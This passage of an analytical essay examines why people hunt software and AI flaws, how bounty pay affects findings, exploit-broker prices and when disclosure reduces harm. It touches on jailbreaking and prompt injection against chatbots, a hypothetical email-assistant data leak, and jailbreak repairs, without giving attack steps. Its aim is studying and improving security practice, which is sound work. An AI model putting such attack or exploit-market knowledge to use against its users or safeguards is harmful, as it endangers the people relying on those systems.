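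Akgul and colleagues scored complaints in the same way. Two communication problems, slow replies (0.130) and disappointing decisions (0.120), scored highest, followed by unclear scope (0.082), poor support from the bounty platform (0.079) and duplicate reports (0.078). Stress and uncertainty, which critics of gig work emphasise, ranked eighth of 16. That ranking may be too low, because people who had already quit over the stress were unlikely to answer the survey.

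Some of these complaints also matter to the public. Two interviewees said they might keep a possible flaw to themselves to avoid an argument about scope. One said that exploiting flaws becomes more attractive when a programme is frustrating. Four thought that platforms side with companies in disputes because the companies pay them.

### Specialists and generalists

An average can hide big differences between researchers. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 2,504 contributors to 82 programmes. About 60% had earned only one bounty. Most of the active ones were generalists who worked on many companies' products, but a smaller group of specialists focused mainly on Chromium and Mozilla, the projects behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers.

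Hata and colleagues emailed the nine active researchers whose addresses they could find, and seven replied. Three of the four generalists said bounties motivated them, and one mentioned helping users. All three specialists chose bounties, reputation, making the product secure and helping users as motives. The specialists typically took days to find a flaw, while the generalists took a few hours.

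Seven people are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible. Someone who uses Firefox every day has a personal reason to want it secure, whereas Petra may never use the email assistant again.

However, caring about a product didn't guarantee loyalty to its official programme. Only one person, a specialist, said they might sell a flaw elsewhere for a high price, and nobody who answered the follow-up questions would sell to criminals. Another specialist wanted to hear back from the developers and not "just throw reports and get money in return". A company could provide that feedback fairly cheaply.

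### People who attacked chatbots for fun

The 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed gave very different reasons for attacking language models. Most did it in their own time, usually for 15 minutes to an afternoon. One described a "trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Some were making art, and one, who came from improvisational theatre, treated posting the results as a performance.

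Most of the 28 people in the study by Inie and colleagues red-teamed AI systems simply for fun, and many were also worried about harm. The researchers prefer not to count opinions, but they define "most" as more than 14 people and "many" as between 7 and 13.

The researchers' worries varied a lot. One wanted the public to see that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, doesn't have AI under control. Another wanted to warn developers that prompt injection makes some applications too risky to build. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the media attention, was the most harmful kind of output. One of them said people needn't care whether an AI says racist things. So even a researcher who wants to prevent harm might never look for something like biased career advice.

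Outside rewards mattered too. Some interviewees worked on companies' red teams or in related research. One gave what they called a banal reason: "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Another had posted a chatbot's rewrite of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it.

Inie and colleagues' results differ from those of Akgul and colleagues mainly because the two teams talked to different people. Akgul and colleagues recruited researchers through bounty platforms and hackers' online channels, so nearly all of them had already chosen a market that pays for flaws. Inie and colleagues finished their interviews about three months before OpenAI opened its first bounty, so anyone who would attack a chatbot only for a bounty had no reason to do so yet. Inie's team also began with the people most active in online discussions, which favours people who like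 an audience.

Both studies can therefore be right about the people they covered, and both kinds of people now test AI systems. In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI rose from 9% in 2024 to 19% in 2025. Those researchers probably resemble the ones Akgul and colleagues studied, while people who post jailbreaks for an audience may still be more like the hobbyists in Inie's study. A study of people who take part in AI bounties would be more useful than either.

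Well-known jailbreakers also differ in what motivates them. Alex Albert, who ran a website that collected jailbreaks, told Fortune (2023) that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. Pliny the Liberator, who has jailbroken models from all the leading companies, presents the work more as a cause. The Latent Space podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI* introduces Pliny as the leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers committed to "radical transparency", and mentions that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic.

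Turning down a company's challenge is better evidence of principle than a survey answer, because it means giving something up. But Pliny also became famous by publishing jailbreaks, so either principle or a desire for publicity could explain the refusal.

### The platforms' own surveys

Bounty platforms and security firms regularly ask hackers why they hack, and the answers vary widely. Infopackets' *Most Hackers Hack for 'Fun', Survey Suggests* describes a poll by the security firm Thycotic at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Wachs cites HackerOne's 2019 survey, and BlackBerry (2019) summarises another from around the same time. HackerOne asked again for *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021). The largest recent survey is Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), with over 2,000 responses.

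| Survey | Money | Learning or career | Fun or challenge | Helping others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thycotic, in Infopackets | 19% | Not given | 51% | 29% ("moral" reasons) |
| HackerOne 2019, in Wachs | 14% | About 40% | 13% | Not given |
| BlackBerry | Not given | 61% (professional development) | 64% | 51% |
| *The 2021 Hacker Report* | 76% | 85% (learning) | 65% | 47% |
| Bugcrowd | 74% | 52% ("opportunities") | 26% (thrill) | 36% |

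The fivefold rise in hackers citing money between HackerOne's 2019 and 2021 surveys is probably due to a change in the form of the question. The 2021 figures add up to far more than 100%, so people could choose several reasons, while the 2019 figures seem to come from a question that allowed only one. Many people want money as well as something else, and a single-choice question doesn't count their interest in money if they pick the other reason. Wachs also points out that the 2019 sample wasn't representative.

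The figures for helping others vary less, from 29% to 51%. Of the 28 people in Inie's sample, 7 to 13 were worried, or 25% to 46%. The samples and questions differ too much to average the figures, but the results suggest that public spirit is one motive among several for a substantial minority.

Akgul and colleagues warn that the platforms' reports seem to be marketing material and that nobody has independently verified them. A platform has to convince companies that hackers are trustworthy and will turn up if the pay is good. Bugcrowd reports evidence for both. Financial gain is the most common motive, and 85% of respondents say that reporting a critical flaw is more important than making money from it. Bugcrowd also advises companies to offer competitive rewards.

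The 85% figure is especially easy to doubt, because agreeing with the statement takes no effort. In the same survey, 65% said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no clear way to report it. Some may have feared a lawsuit, so this doesn't make them hypocrites, but it does show that people who sincerely believe in reporting flaws may not do so when it is inconvenient. Bugcrowd, which runs reporting programmes for companies, recommends that companies set one up.

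Three quarters of respondents also said hacking was becoming more about money than curiosity or fun, although 61% had hacked something purely for laughs. That opinion is about other hackers as much as themselves, and a single survey can't show a trend.

### Researchers with salaries

People with a salary or a grant do much of the testing of AI, and surveys of bounty platforms mostly don't cover their motives. The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* had created or reused collections of test prompts, and 15 of them were PhD students. Some became interested when they saw ordinary users get around a chatbot's safeguards. One, an entrepreneur in India, had read Reddit posts in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Others wanted to solve a technical problem, to check models against the European Union's AI Act, or to enter a competition.

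Several researchers cared most about fixing flaws. One complained that many attack methods reveal only narrow problems, and was looking for ways to find and fix flaws on a larger scale. Another, trained in machine learning, didn't much like work that consists of rewriting prompts, because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology".

That remark may help explain why Piao and colleagues found that academics, like companies, concentrate on technical vulnerabilities. Academics don't have to follow a bounty table, but a doctoral student who wants a career has to impress other machine learning researchers, who value new and efficient methods. Patiently comparing a chatbot's answers to people with different names might help more users, but it may look less original.

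Company staff are harder to study. The research team invited 16 people from industry and only three agreed to an interview.

Research on penetration testers mostly covers topics other than their motives. *A qualitative study of penetration testers* draws on 24 interviews to study security in the organisations that hire testers. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), based on 12 interviews, examines how security professionals choose their attacks. It cites a doctoral thesis that describes hackers as curious, highly self-motivated and comfortable with ambiguity. This sounds right, but it would also describe many people in other fields, such as chemists.

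*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) cites a survey by the security firm Cobalt of 602 security and development professionals, in which 58% reported burnout and 54% of those in security wanted to leave their jobs. Not all of them were penetration testers, and someone can love breaking into systems but hate writing the reports. Still, if half the people in a field want to quit, salary is presumably part of why they stay.

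### How far to trust the answers

All these studies rely on what researchers say about their own motives, and some motives sound better than others. A researcher may be more willing to tell an interviewer "I want to make the internet safer" than "I like humiliating big companies", because the second answer might lose them invitations.

The nicer motives also don't distinguish ethical hackers from unethical ones. *Malicious User Experience Design Research for Cybersecurity* (2018) describes interviews with 54 Israeli hackers about behaviour that society considered deviant. They talked about fun, thrills and curiosity, much as Inie's interviewees did, but also about power and revenge. The same paper reports a study by Madarie in which curiosity and intellectual challenge had no relation to how often people hacked. If that holds for AI testers, curiosity may be a reason they give for testing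 without being what leads them to do it. Or nearly all hackers may be curious, in which case curiosity couldn't explain why some hack more than others.

People also have mixed motives, and may not know which one matters most. Petra might honestly say that she tests for fun, and learn how much the money mattered only when the bounty ended and she turned to a different kind of puzzle.

Researchers' motives can also change over a career. For *Why do young people start and continue with ethical hacking?*, Noordegraaf and Weulen Kranenbarg (2023) interviewed 15 ethical hackers who had started before they were 18. An early interest in computers, a wish to make systems more secure and a sense of moral duty to report flaws had helped them begin. Friends, parents, other hackers and positive reactions from system owners became more important later.

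This is the best evidence here for the public-service view, since it suggests that some people feel a duty before anyone offers them money. But the participants had all become ethical hackers and were recalling their teenage years, so they may remember their motives as more principled than they were. The sample also left out teenagers who started with the same sense of duty but lost interest.

The bounty researchers in Akgul's rating survey were mostly young, and at least 90 of the 159 had been doing the work for two years or less. Money may become less important to them once they have a security job, or more important once they have children, but a single survey can't measure such changes.

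### What would settle it

Researchers could first measure how much people exaggerate their altruism, using an established method called a list experiment. Half the respondents see four reasons for hacking and say how many apply to them, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "for the greater good". If the first group averages 1.9 reasons and the second 2.2, about 30% of people hack partly for the greater good, and no one has had to claim that motive openly. If 36% claim it when asked directly, as in Bugcrowd's survey, some of them are probably exaggerating.

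The method needs a lot of people. With 1,000 in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one reason, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A survey as large as Bugcrowd's could detect gross exaggeration, but not the six-point gap in this example.

Researchers' behaviour would be better evidence of their motives than any questionnaire. A platform could invite researchers to the same new programme, randomly assigning each a message about either the bounty or the people at risk, and count the valid reports from each group. It could also follow the same researchers for five years and ask about their motives each year. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) examines what researchers do after a company raises its rewards, which shows how much higher rewards change their behaviour but not why they started looking for flaws.

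Platforms could also check whether researchers who say they want to help are more willing to report flaws that pay nothing. They would have to account for the fact that some researchers use unpaid programmes to practise or build a reputation. The clearest evidence would be a report that earns neither money nor credit. If Petra proved that an AI system gave biased career advice and reported it anonymously for no pay, it would be hard to argue that she did it for a bounty.

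## Whether higher pay brings better findings

A company can't do much about researchers' motives, but it can change what it pays them. Economists measure how much people respond with the *supply elasticity*:

supply elasticity = percentage change in flaws reported / percentage change in reward

Suppose a company raises its average reward by 50%, from $1,000 to $1,500, and valid reports rise by 37%, from 100 to 137 a year. The elasticity is 37/50, or 0.74. The company's total spending on rewards more than doubles, from $100,000 to $205,500, because it also pays the higher reward for the 100 reports it would have received anyway. Each of the 37 additional reports therefore costs it about $2,850.

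The formula counts all flaws equally, however severe. If a higher reward leads researchers to find ten critical flaws instead of ten trivial ones, the elasticity is zero, but the company still benefits.

### Google's 2024 increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty. The maximum for its most sensitive systems roughly tripled, from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important systems stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang and colleagues compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it, using data on more than 900 flaws from 487 researchers. For comparison, they used 367 flaws from 199 researchers in two other Google programmes that the increase didn't cover.

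They measured the value of a flaw in three ways. *Tier 0* flaws are in the systems where a break-in would do the most damage. *High-merit* reports are ones that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional. *Severity* depends on what the attack can do, in whichever system it happens. A single flaw can count under all three.

| Flaws | Additional flaws per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
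| All | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| High merit | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| Tier 0 | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Total reports rose by 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month, while Google's average reward rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Multiplying these figures gives a monthly bill that rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. That would be a bad deal if the additional flaws were ordinary.

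The monthly averages imply that researchers found about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the pay increase and 20 in the six months after it. The elasticity of 7.24 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the six found before the increase. If there had been nine, it would have been about 4.6. But even the bottom of the interval is far above the elasticity for all flaws.

The share of flaws rated high or critical in severity, however, rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be due to chance. The higher rewards seem to have led researchers to look in more important places and write better reports, but there is little sign that the typical attack became more dangerous.

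### How firm the result is

A simple comparison of averages would mislead if reports had already been rising before July 2024. Wang and colleagues therefore also fitted one straight line to the months before the increase and another to the months after it:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of flaws in a month, and T is the number of months since July 2024, which is negative for earlier months. D is 0 before the pay increase and 1 from July onwards. The old trend is α + β₀T, β₁ is the jump in July, β₂ is the change in the slope afterwards, and ε is whatever the lines don't explain. The change in slope matters because a flaw can take months to find, so a researcher who starts work in July may have nothing to report until October.

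The estimated jump for all flaws is 13 a month, but the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to 29, so the true effect could be zero. For Tier 0 flaws, both the jump and the steeper slope are statistically clear. For high-merit reports, only the steeper slope is clear, as one would expect if good reports take time.

The method cannot separate the effect of higher rewards from the effects of other changes at about the same time. In October 2024 Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, which had accounted for roughly 40% of the reports, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues left out all cloud flaws, total reports no longer rose, though Tier 0 flaws and high-merit reports still did. But in December a large grant drew some of the best researchers away from their usual work, which would make the higher rewards look less effective than they were.

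It is somewhat reassuring that reports to the comparison programmes rose by only 11%. But the average reward in those programmes rose by 76%, even though the July increase didn't apply to them. The average depends on which flaws researchers report as well as on the reward table, so it is an unreliable measure of how much more generous a company has become.

Google also reorganised its reward table in July 2024, from four columns of systems to five. Tier 2's share of all flaws then fell by 15 percentage points, with the other three tiers making up the difference. Researchers may have moved to better-paid targets, but reviewers could also have started putting similar flaws in different tiers. The rise in high-merit reports suggests that relabelling isn't the whole explanation, because merit is rated separately from tier.

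### Who found the additional flaws

People who had reported to Google before the pay increase found fewer flaws in total afterwards, which is normal because some lose interest or run out of ideas. But they were the main source of the additional high-value flaws. Newcomers accounted for much of the rise in the total number of flaws. Google didn't attract noticeably more newcomers than before, but a few were very productive.

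Wang and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of researcher. Professionals treat bounties as a major source of income, and may always have been able to find Tier 0 flaws but had better-paid work. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using Google's products, or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but beyond that a higher reward makes little difference.

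*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that HackerOne's programme managers had noticed something similar years earlier. They said newcomers hardly care about the size of the bounty because they want exposure, while the best hackers care more because they have other offers. The best hackers matter a lot because the top 7% on the platform submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports.

This makes the benefit to the public harder to judge. If a highly skilled researcher leaves another company's bounty programme for Google's, Google's users gain at the expense of the other company's users. Wang and colleagues found that few researchers moved between Google's own programmes, but they had no data on moves from other companies. If every large company tripled its rewards at once, each would probably gain less than Google did alone.

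Higher pay also isn't the only way to get good reports. In 2025 the comparison programmes received more high-merit reports, most of them about AI products that Google had newly opened to researchers. This fits Akgul and colleagues' finding that scope matters more to researchers than rewards. The number of Tier 0 flaws and high-merit reports in the main programme declined later in 2025, possibly because researchers had already found the easier flaws.

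### The low estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about pay. They analysed over 3,800 monthly records from bounty programmes on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020, and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, which received four valid reports a month. By their main estimate, doubling the bounty would bring such a programme about one more report every two months. They concluded that researchers are "largely motivated by non-pecuniary factors", and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to such companies.

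The two results mostly agree. Google's elasticity for all flaws was 0.21, barely above the HackerOne range. The large response was in the most valuable flaws, which Sridhar and Ng couldn't examine separately because they had no reliable data on severity. Only about 1% of Google's flaws were Tier 0 before the pay increase, so a tenfold rise in them added 8% to the total.

Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that the missing data on severity probably makes their estimate too low. Critical flaws take longer to find and earn more, so the months with the highest average bounties may be months with few reports. They used statistical techniques to separate cause from effect for the speed of repairs and the arrival of new programmes, but not for bounties. If some companies raise their bounties because reports have fallen, high bounties will look less effective than they are.

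Their conclusion about motives is a bigger problem, because elasticity is based on the number of flaws reported, not the effort spent looking for them. Suppose Petra and nine other people care only about money, and a higher bounty makes them all search twice as long. If the product has only four flaws they can find, the company gets four reports either way, and the elasticity is zero. A low elasticity may mean that researchers don't care much about money, or that they have already found nearly everything they can.

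A weak response to a higher bounty also doesn't show that researchers would keep working without one. Oyama and colleagues report that the maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source tool whose bounty has since ended, acknowledged that even a smaller reward discourages some highly skilled professionals.

The evidence favours companies raising their top rewards and leaving the rest roughly alone. In November 2026, OpenAI instead raised mostly the lower ranges. That may make sense if those ranges had fallen so low that skilled people ignored them. But at an elasticity of 0.2, paying four times as much would bring only about a third more reports.

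### Whether pay drives out goodwill

These calculations don't account for the possibility that pay weakens researchers' other motives. Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood discourages people who would have given it out of public spirit, and attracts some who have a reason to hide an illness. In an experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci (1971), students who had been paid to solve puzzles spent less free time on them once the pay stopped. Deci thought they had begun to see the puzzles as something one does for money.

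In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that students who got a tiny payment for each correct answer on a test did worse than students who got nothing per answer, while those who got a larger payment did better than both. On this evidence, the riskiest bounty is a very small one. A researcher who would have been happy with a thank-you letter might resent $200 for two weeks of work.

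Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sridhar and Ng tested this idea on bounties, and their data couldn't have settled it because both studied only programmes that already paid. Few people claim that raising an already large reward puts researchers off, and the Google results suggest that it doesn't. Any damage would show up in work that nobody pays for, such as reports of biased answers.

A company could test fairly cheaply whether paying for reports of one kind of flaw reduces unpaid reports of other kinds. It could introduce the bounty in a randomly chosen half of its products and count the unpaid reports in both halves. If unpaid reports fell where the bounty was on offer, the company would still need to check whether researchers had lost their goodwill or had run out of spare time.

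Very large rewards could also do harm by drawing people away from more useful jobs. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* warns that if an organisation focused on defence offered six-figure sums for flaws, talented developers and testers might quit and live off a couple of finds a year. That would leave fewer people to prevent flaws in software. HackerOne's customers pay the bounties, so they would probably welcome this argument.

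Some bug bounties now offer six-figure rewards, but most researchers could not live on what companies pay. The security firm Sophos advertised up to $80,000 for a single flaw in 2025. According to its *bug bounties in the mythos era*, it paid $59,400 in total that year for just over 52 reports, or about $1,100 each. About 420 people took part, so the average participant earned $141.

### What brokers and criminals pay

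A researcher who finds a serious flaw can sometimes sell it to a broker instead of the maker. Brokers resell these secret flaws, often to governments that want to break into phones. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* compares the price list of one broker, Crowdfense, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organiser reports every flaw to the maker.

| Target | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense price |
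|---|---|---|
| Phone, complete attack | $150,000 to $250,000 | $5 million to $7 million |
| Home router | $3,000 to $25,000 | $50,000 |

Trend Micro estimates the difference at about 20 to 40 times for phones and two to five times for home routers, although $50,000 is nearly 17 times the smallest router prize. Other brokers have offered more. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million, and its chief executive said rivals were probably paying more than they publicly listed, SecurityWeek reported.

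A researcher with a complete attack on a phone could win $250,000 for it at the contest or try to sell it to a broker offering $5 million. If money were all that mattered, they would choose the contest only if they thought the broker had less than a 5% chance of paying. Some may distrust brokers that much or fear legal trouble. The two attacks may also differ, because the $5 million is for one that works without the victim clicking on anything. But the gap is so large that conscience, public credit or a wish to stay out of spying probably matters to many who accept the smaller sum.

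Trend Micro, which runs the contest, gives similar reasons. Sellers get public credit, don't have to deal with the maker themselves, and can be confident that nobody will use the flaw for an attack. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, though that doesn't make it wrong. The more serious problem is that people who sell to brokers don't announce it, so nobody can say what share of researchers turn the money down.

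Criminal markets pay much less than brokers. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible false identity to get into a well-known Russian criminal forum, then studied its trade from 2010 to 2017. A ready-made attack cost between $150 and $8,000, similar to or more than bounties for comparable flaws. Attacks on Microsoft products cost the most.

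These prices threaten bounties less than they seem to. Most of the attacks Allodi found for sale used flaws that were already public, and half of the new ones appeared more than three months after the flaw did. The buyers were counting on people who hadn't updated their software. The makers already knew about these flaws, so nobody had to choose between reporting them and selling them. Selling such attacks would also work badly against an AI assistant that runs on its maker's servers, because one repair protects every user at once.

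Some indirect evidence suggests that criminal buyers compete for new flaws. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, has suggested that hackers are less likely to report a flaw when criminals can easily turn it into money, as they can with stolen bank accounts. But banks also spend heavily on security, so they may have fewer flaws to report.

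A bounty doesn't have to match the criminal price to be useful. In the model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, each hacker compares the bounty with what they could gain by misusing the flaw. Raising the bounty wins over hackers for whom the two amounts are close, but not those who could gain far more from an attack. These remaining attackers may even search harder. In some cases in the model, a company should lower its bounty as more cooperative hackers join.

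Most people who report flaws never face a choice like this. The broker prices that Trend Micro lists are for flaws in phones, browsers, servers and network equipment, and none is for getting an AI model to misbehave. A criminal might not pay much for Petra's email leak either, since the attack works in only 3 of 20 tries, so she may be giving up very little when she reports it for $1,500.

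## Whether finding flaws makes people safer

Petra's report protects email users only if somebody would otherwise have found the leak and used it. If not, the company has spent $1,500 and some of its engineers' time on a mistake that would have hurt nobody. Publishing the report could even do harm, because criminals could use it to attack any other email assistants that have the same weakness.

### Rescorla's argument

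Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that much of the work of finding ordinary software flaws may be useless or even harmful. He compared what happens when a researcher finds a flaw with what happens when an attacker does. After a researcher reports a flaw, the software's maker publishes a warning and a fix together. Attackers learn about the flaw from the warning and attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix, which at the time could take people months. If an attacker finds the flaw first, he and a few associates exploit it in secret until somebody notices. Then the maker publishes its warning, and the same public attacks follow.

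So it is better for a researcher to find a flaw than for an attacker to find it. But a researcher who has just found one can also say nothing, and perhaps nobody else will ever find it. By Rescorla's reasoning, publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

Suppose secret attacks using a flaw would do $2 million of harm and public ones $8 million, and let p be the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently. Publishing the flaw leads to $8 million of harm for certain. Staying silent leads to both kinds of attack, and so $10 million of harm, with probability p. Publishing therefore does less expected harm only if p is above 80%.

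To estimate p, Rescorla used a US government catalogue of flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws, researchers should find fewer as it ages, and an attacker has a fair chance of finding any particular one that is left. If the rate never falls, there may be so many flaws that two people will hardly ever find the same one. Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, with between 39 and 111 flaws each. He found no statistically significant decline for any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

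He then worked out the best case for researchers. He pooled 1,391 flaws, ignored biases that exaggerate the decline, and assumed that attackers would eventually find every flaw. His fitted curve implies about a 22% chance that an attacker will find a particular flaw within a year. Even then, publishing brings the public attacks forward, and most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If they value a loss 3% less for each year of delay, publishing is worthwhile only when an attacker's discovery would do at least 12% more harm than a researcher's. If they value it 12% less, the attacker's discovery has to do at least 52% more harm. In the example above it does 25% more, so publishing would be worthwhile at the 3% rate but not at the 12% rate.

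The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon told Rescorla that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. Arnold Reinhold objected that attackers differ, and that organised criminals and hostile governments were probably collecting flaws for later use. Rescorla expected secret attacks to come to light quickly, perhaps within a month, but a government that uses a flaw against three carefully chosen people might keep it secret for years.

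Rescorla also made two exceptions that apply to AI companies. He thought research into new kinds of flaw could well be worthwhile, and he accepted that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without revealing it. Software makers could rarely do that in 2005, but the company behind Petra's email assistant can, so her report need not lead to public attacks on its users.

### The trade-off as a sum

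A simpler version of the argument treats secret and public harm alike and includes the cost of the work, which Rescorla left out:

expected gain = (p − q) × H − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before it disappeared anyway | 15% or 1% |
| q | The chance that disclosure lets attackers use the flaw before users have protection | 2% |
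| H | The harm if attackers use the flaw | $10 million |
| C | The cost of finding, reporting and repairing it | $100,000 |

With p at 15%, the gain is 13% of $10 million, minus $100,000, or $1.2 million. With p at 1%, disclosure does $100,000 more harm than good and the work costs another $100,000, for a total loss of $200,000. The break-even point is 3%.

A company can influence q more easily than p. It can repair the flaw before anyone publishes, or install updates automatically. If Petra waited for the repair, q for her leak would be close to zero for the company's own users. But if three other assistants have the same weakness and nobody has told their makers, q also has to cover their users, who may outnumber the first company's.

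### Whether flaws run out

Later research was more favorable to flaw-finding than Rescorla's. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied flaws reported over seven and a half years in 15 versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. Of these flaws, 62% were already in the first of those versions, and there was strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer of these older flaws as the years passed.

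Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code.

Fewer reports could also mean that people lost interest in old code. Rescorla's data had the same problem, since his only measure of how hard people were looking was the number of flaws they found. But data from two products over such long periods is decent evidence that researchers can use up the flaws in a program, at least when its developers keep most of the old code.

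AI companies don't usually keep a model that long. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to GPT-5.6 by July. The server code around a chatbot may age like OpenBSD, but each new model could bring back flaws that testers had helped remove from the last one. It could also remove a flaw that nobody had reported, in which case p was lower than it looked.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies in 2017 measured *rediscovery*, in which a second party independently finds a flaw someone else has already found. Their results differed quite a lot.

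The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined data from 2002 to 2016 on a private collection of *zero-days*, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had discovered only 0.87% of the flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead used the bug records of four products. Of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had a duplicate report from a different person or organisation. They had published a higher figure a few months earlier, then discovered that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw twice. They checked the records by hand and corrected the figure.

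The table shows what each rate would mean for the sum above, with the other figures unchanged.

| Estimate | Rediscovery rate | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, after 90 days | 0.87% | −$213,000 |
| Herr and colleagues, OpenSSL | 3.5% | +$50,000 |
| RAND, after one year | 5.7% | +$270,000 |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | +$780,000 |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | +$970,000 |
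| Herr and colleagues, Firefox | 14.0% | +$1.1 million |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | +$1.89 million |
| RAND, after 14 years | 40% | +$3.7 million |

Much of the gap comes from the studies counting different kinds of flaws. The owners of a secret collection want flaws that nobody else will find, and probably leave out the obvious ones. Bug records contain flaws that somebody found and chose to report, often in products with a bounty and many people looking. The rates from bug records seem more relevant for judging a bounty, because Petra is more likely to find the kind of flaw that other people also find.

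Flaws that are easier to find get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. So attackers are often less likely to find the flaws that would do the most harm, and multiplying the average chance that an attacker finds a flaw by the harm of a critical flaw would exaggerate the benefit.

Neither study measures p, because attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet don't appear in any records. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines RAND's collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose, so it leaves out those attackers. Bug records also miss some honest finders. Two parties discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one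 of them. These gaps lower the published rates. But most of the second finders in the bug records were researchers or the maker's own staff, and p should count only attackers, so the rates could equally be too high.

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly a result of the method, since people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has published a fix. But it suggests that a company that leaves a report unread for a month takes on much of the avoidable risk.

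It also gives companies a reason to value duplicate reports. If four more people report Petra's leak within a month, the company has good evidence that a criminal could have found it too, and that the $1,500 it paid her was well spent.

### What AI tools do to the estimates

Both studies came out years before people could ask a language model to search a program for flaws. An older tool, the *fuzzer*, gives some idea of what to expect. It feeds junk data into a program until the program crashes. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when an outsider and Google's fuzzers both found it, because attackers can run a widely available tool just as easily. If thousands of people ask the same AI model to examine the same browser, they will probably find many of the same flaws. So p should rise most for the flaws that models find easily.

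More attackers may also be looking for flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. According to Axios, the signatories expect AI to make sophisticated attack skills cheaper and easier to get. The letter is a warning rather than a measurement, and some signatories sell security products.

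AI could also raise q. Rescorla pointed out that disclosure does more damage when attackers can quickly turn a published flaw into a working attack, and AI helps them do this. If p rises from 6% to 20% while q rises from 2% to 10%, the gain in the example grows from $300,000 to $900,000. If q rises to 25% instead, disclosure causes a loss of $600,000. Faster repairs, which reduce q, therefore become more valuable as AI tools improve.

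### When the repair doesn't hold

For a jailbreak, the sum needs another term, because a repair may stop only some of the attacks. If f is the share of the harm from attackers that the repair actually prevents, then:

expected gain = (f × p − q) × H − C

If an attacker has a 15% chance of finding the flaw (p) and the other figures stay the same, the work breaks even when the repair stops 20% of attacks (f). A less effective repair isn't worth making, even though the attacker has a fairly good chance of finding the flaw.

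Rescorla's worry about an unlimited stock of flaws applies much more to jailbreaks than to OpenBSD. If a chatbot has 1,000 jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and the company blocks one, an attacker needs about 0.1% more attempts to find another, so the fix provides almost no protection.

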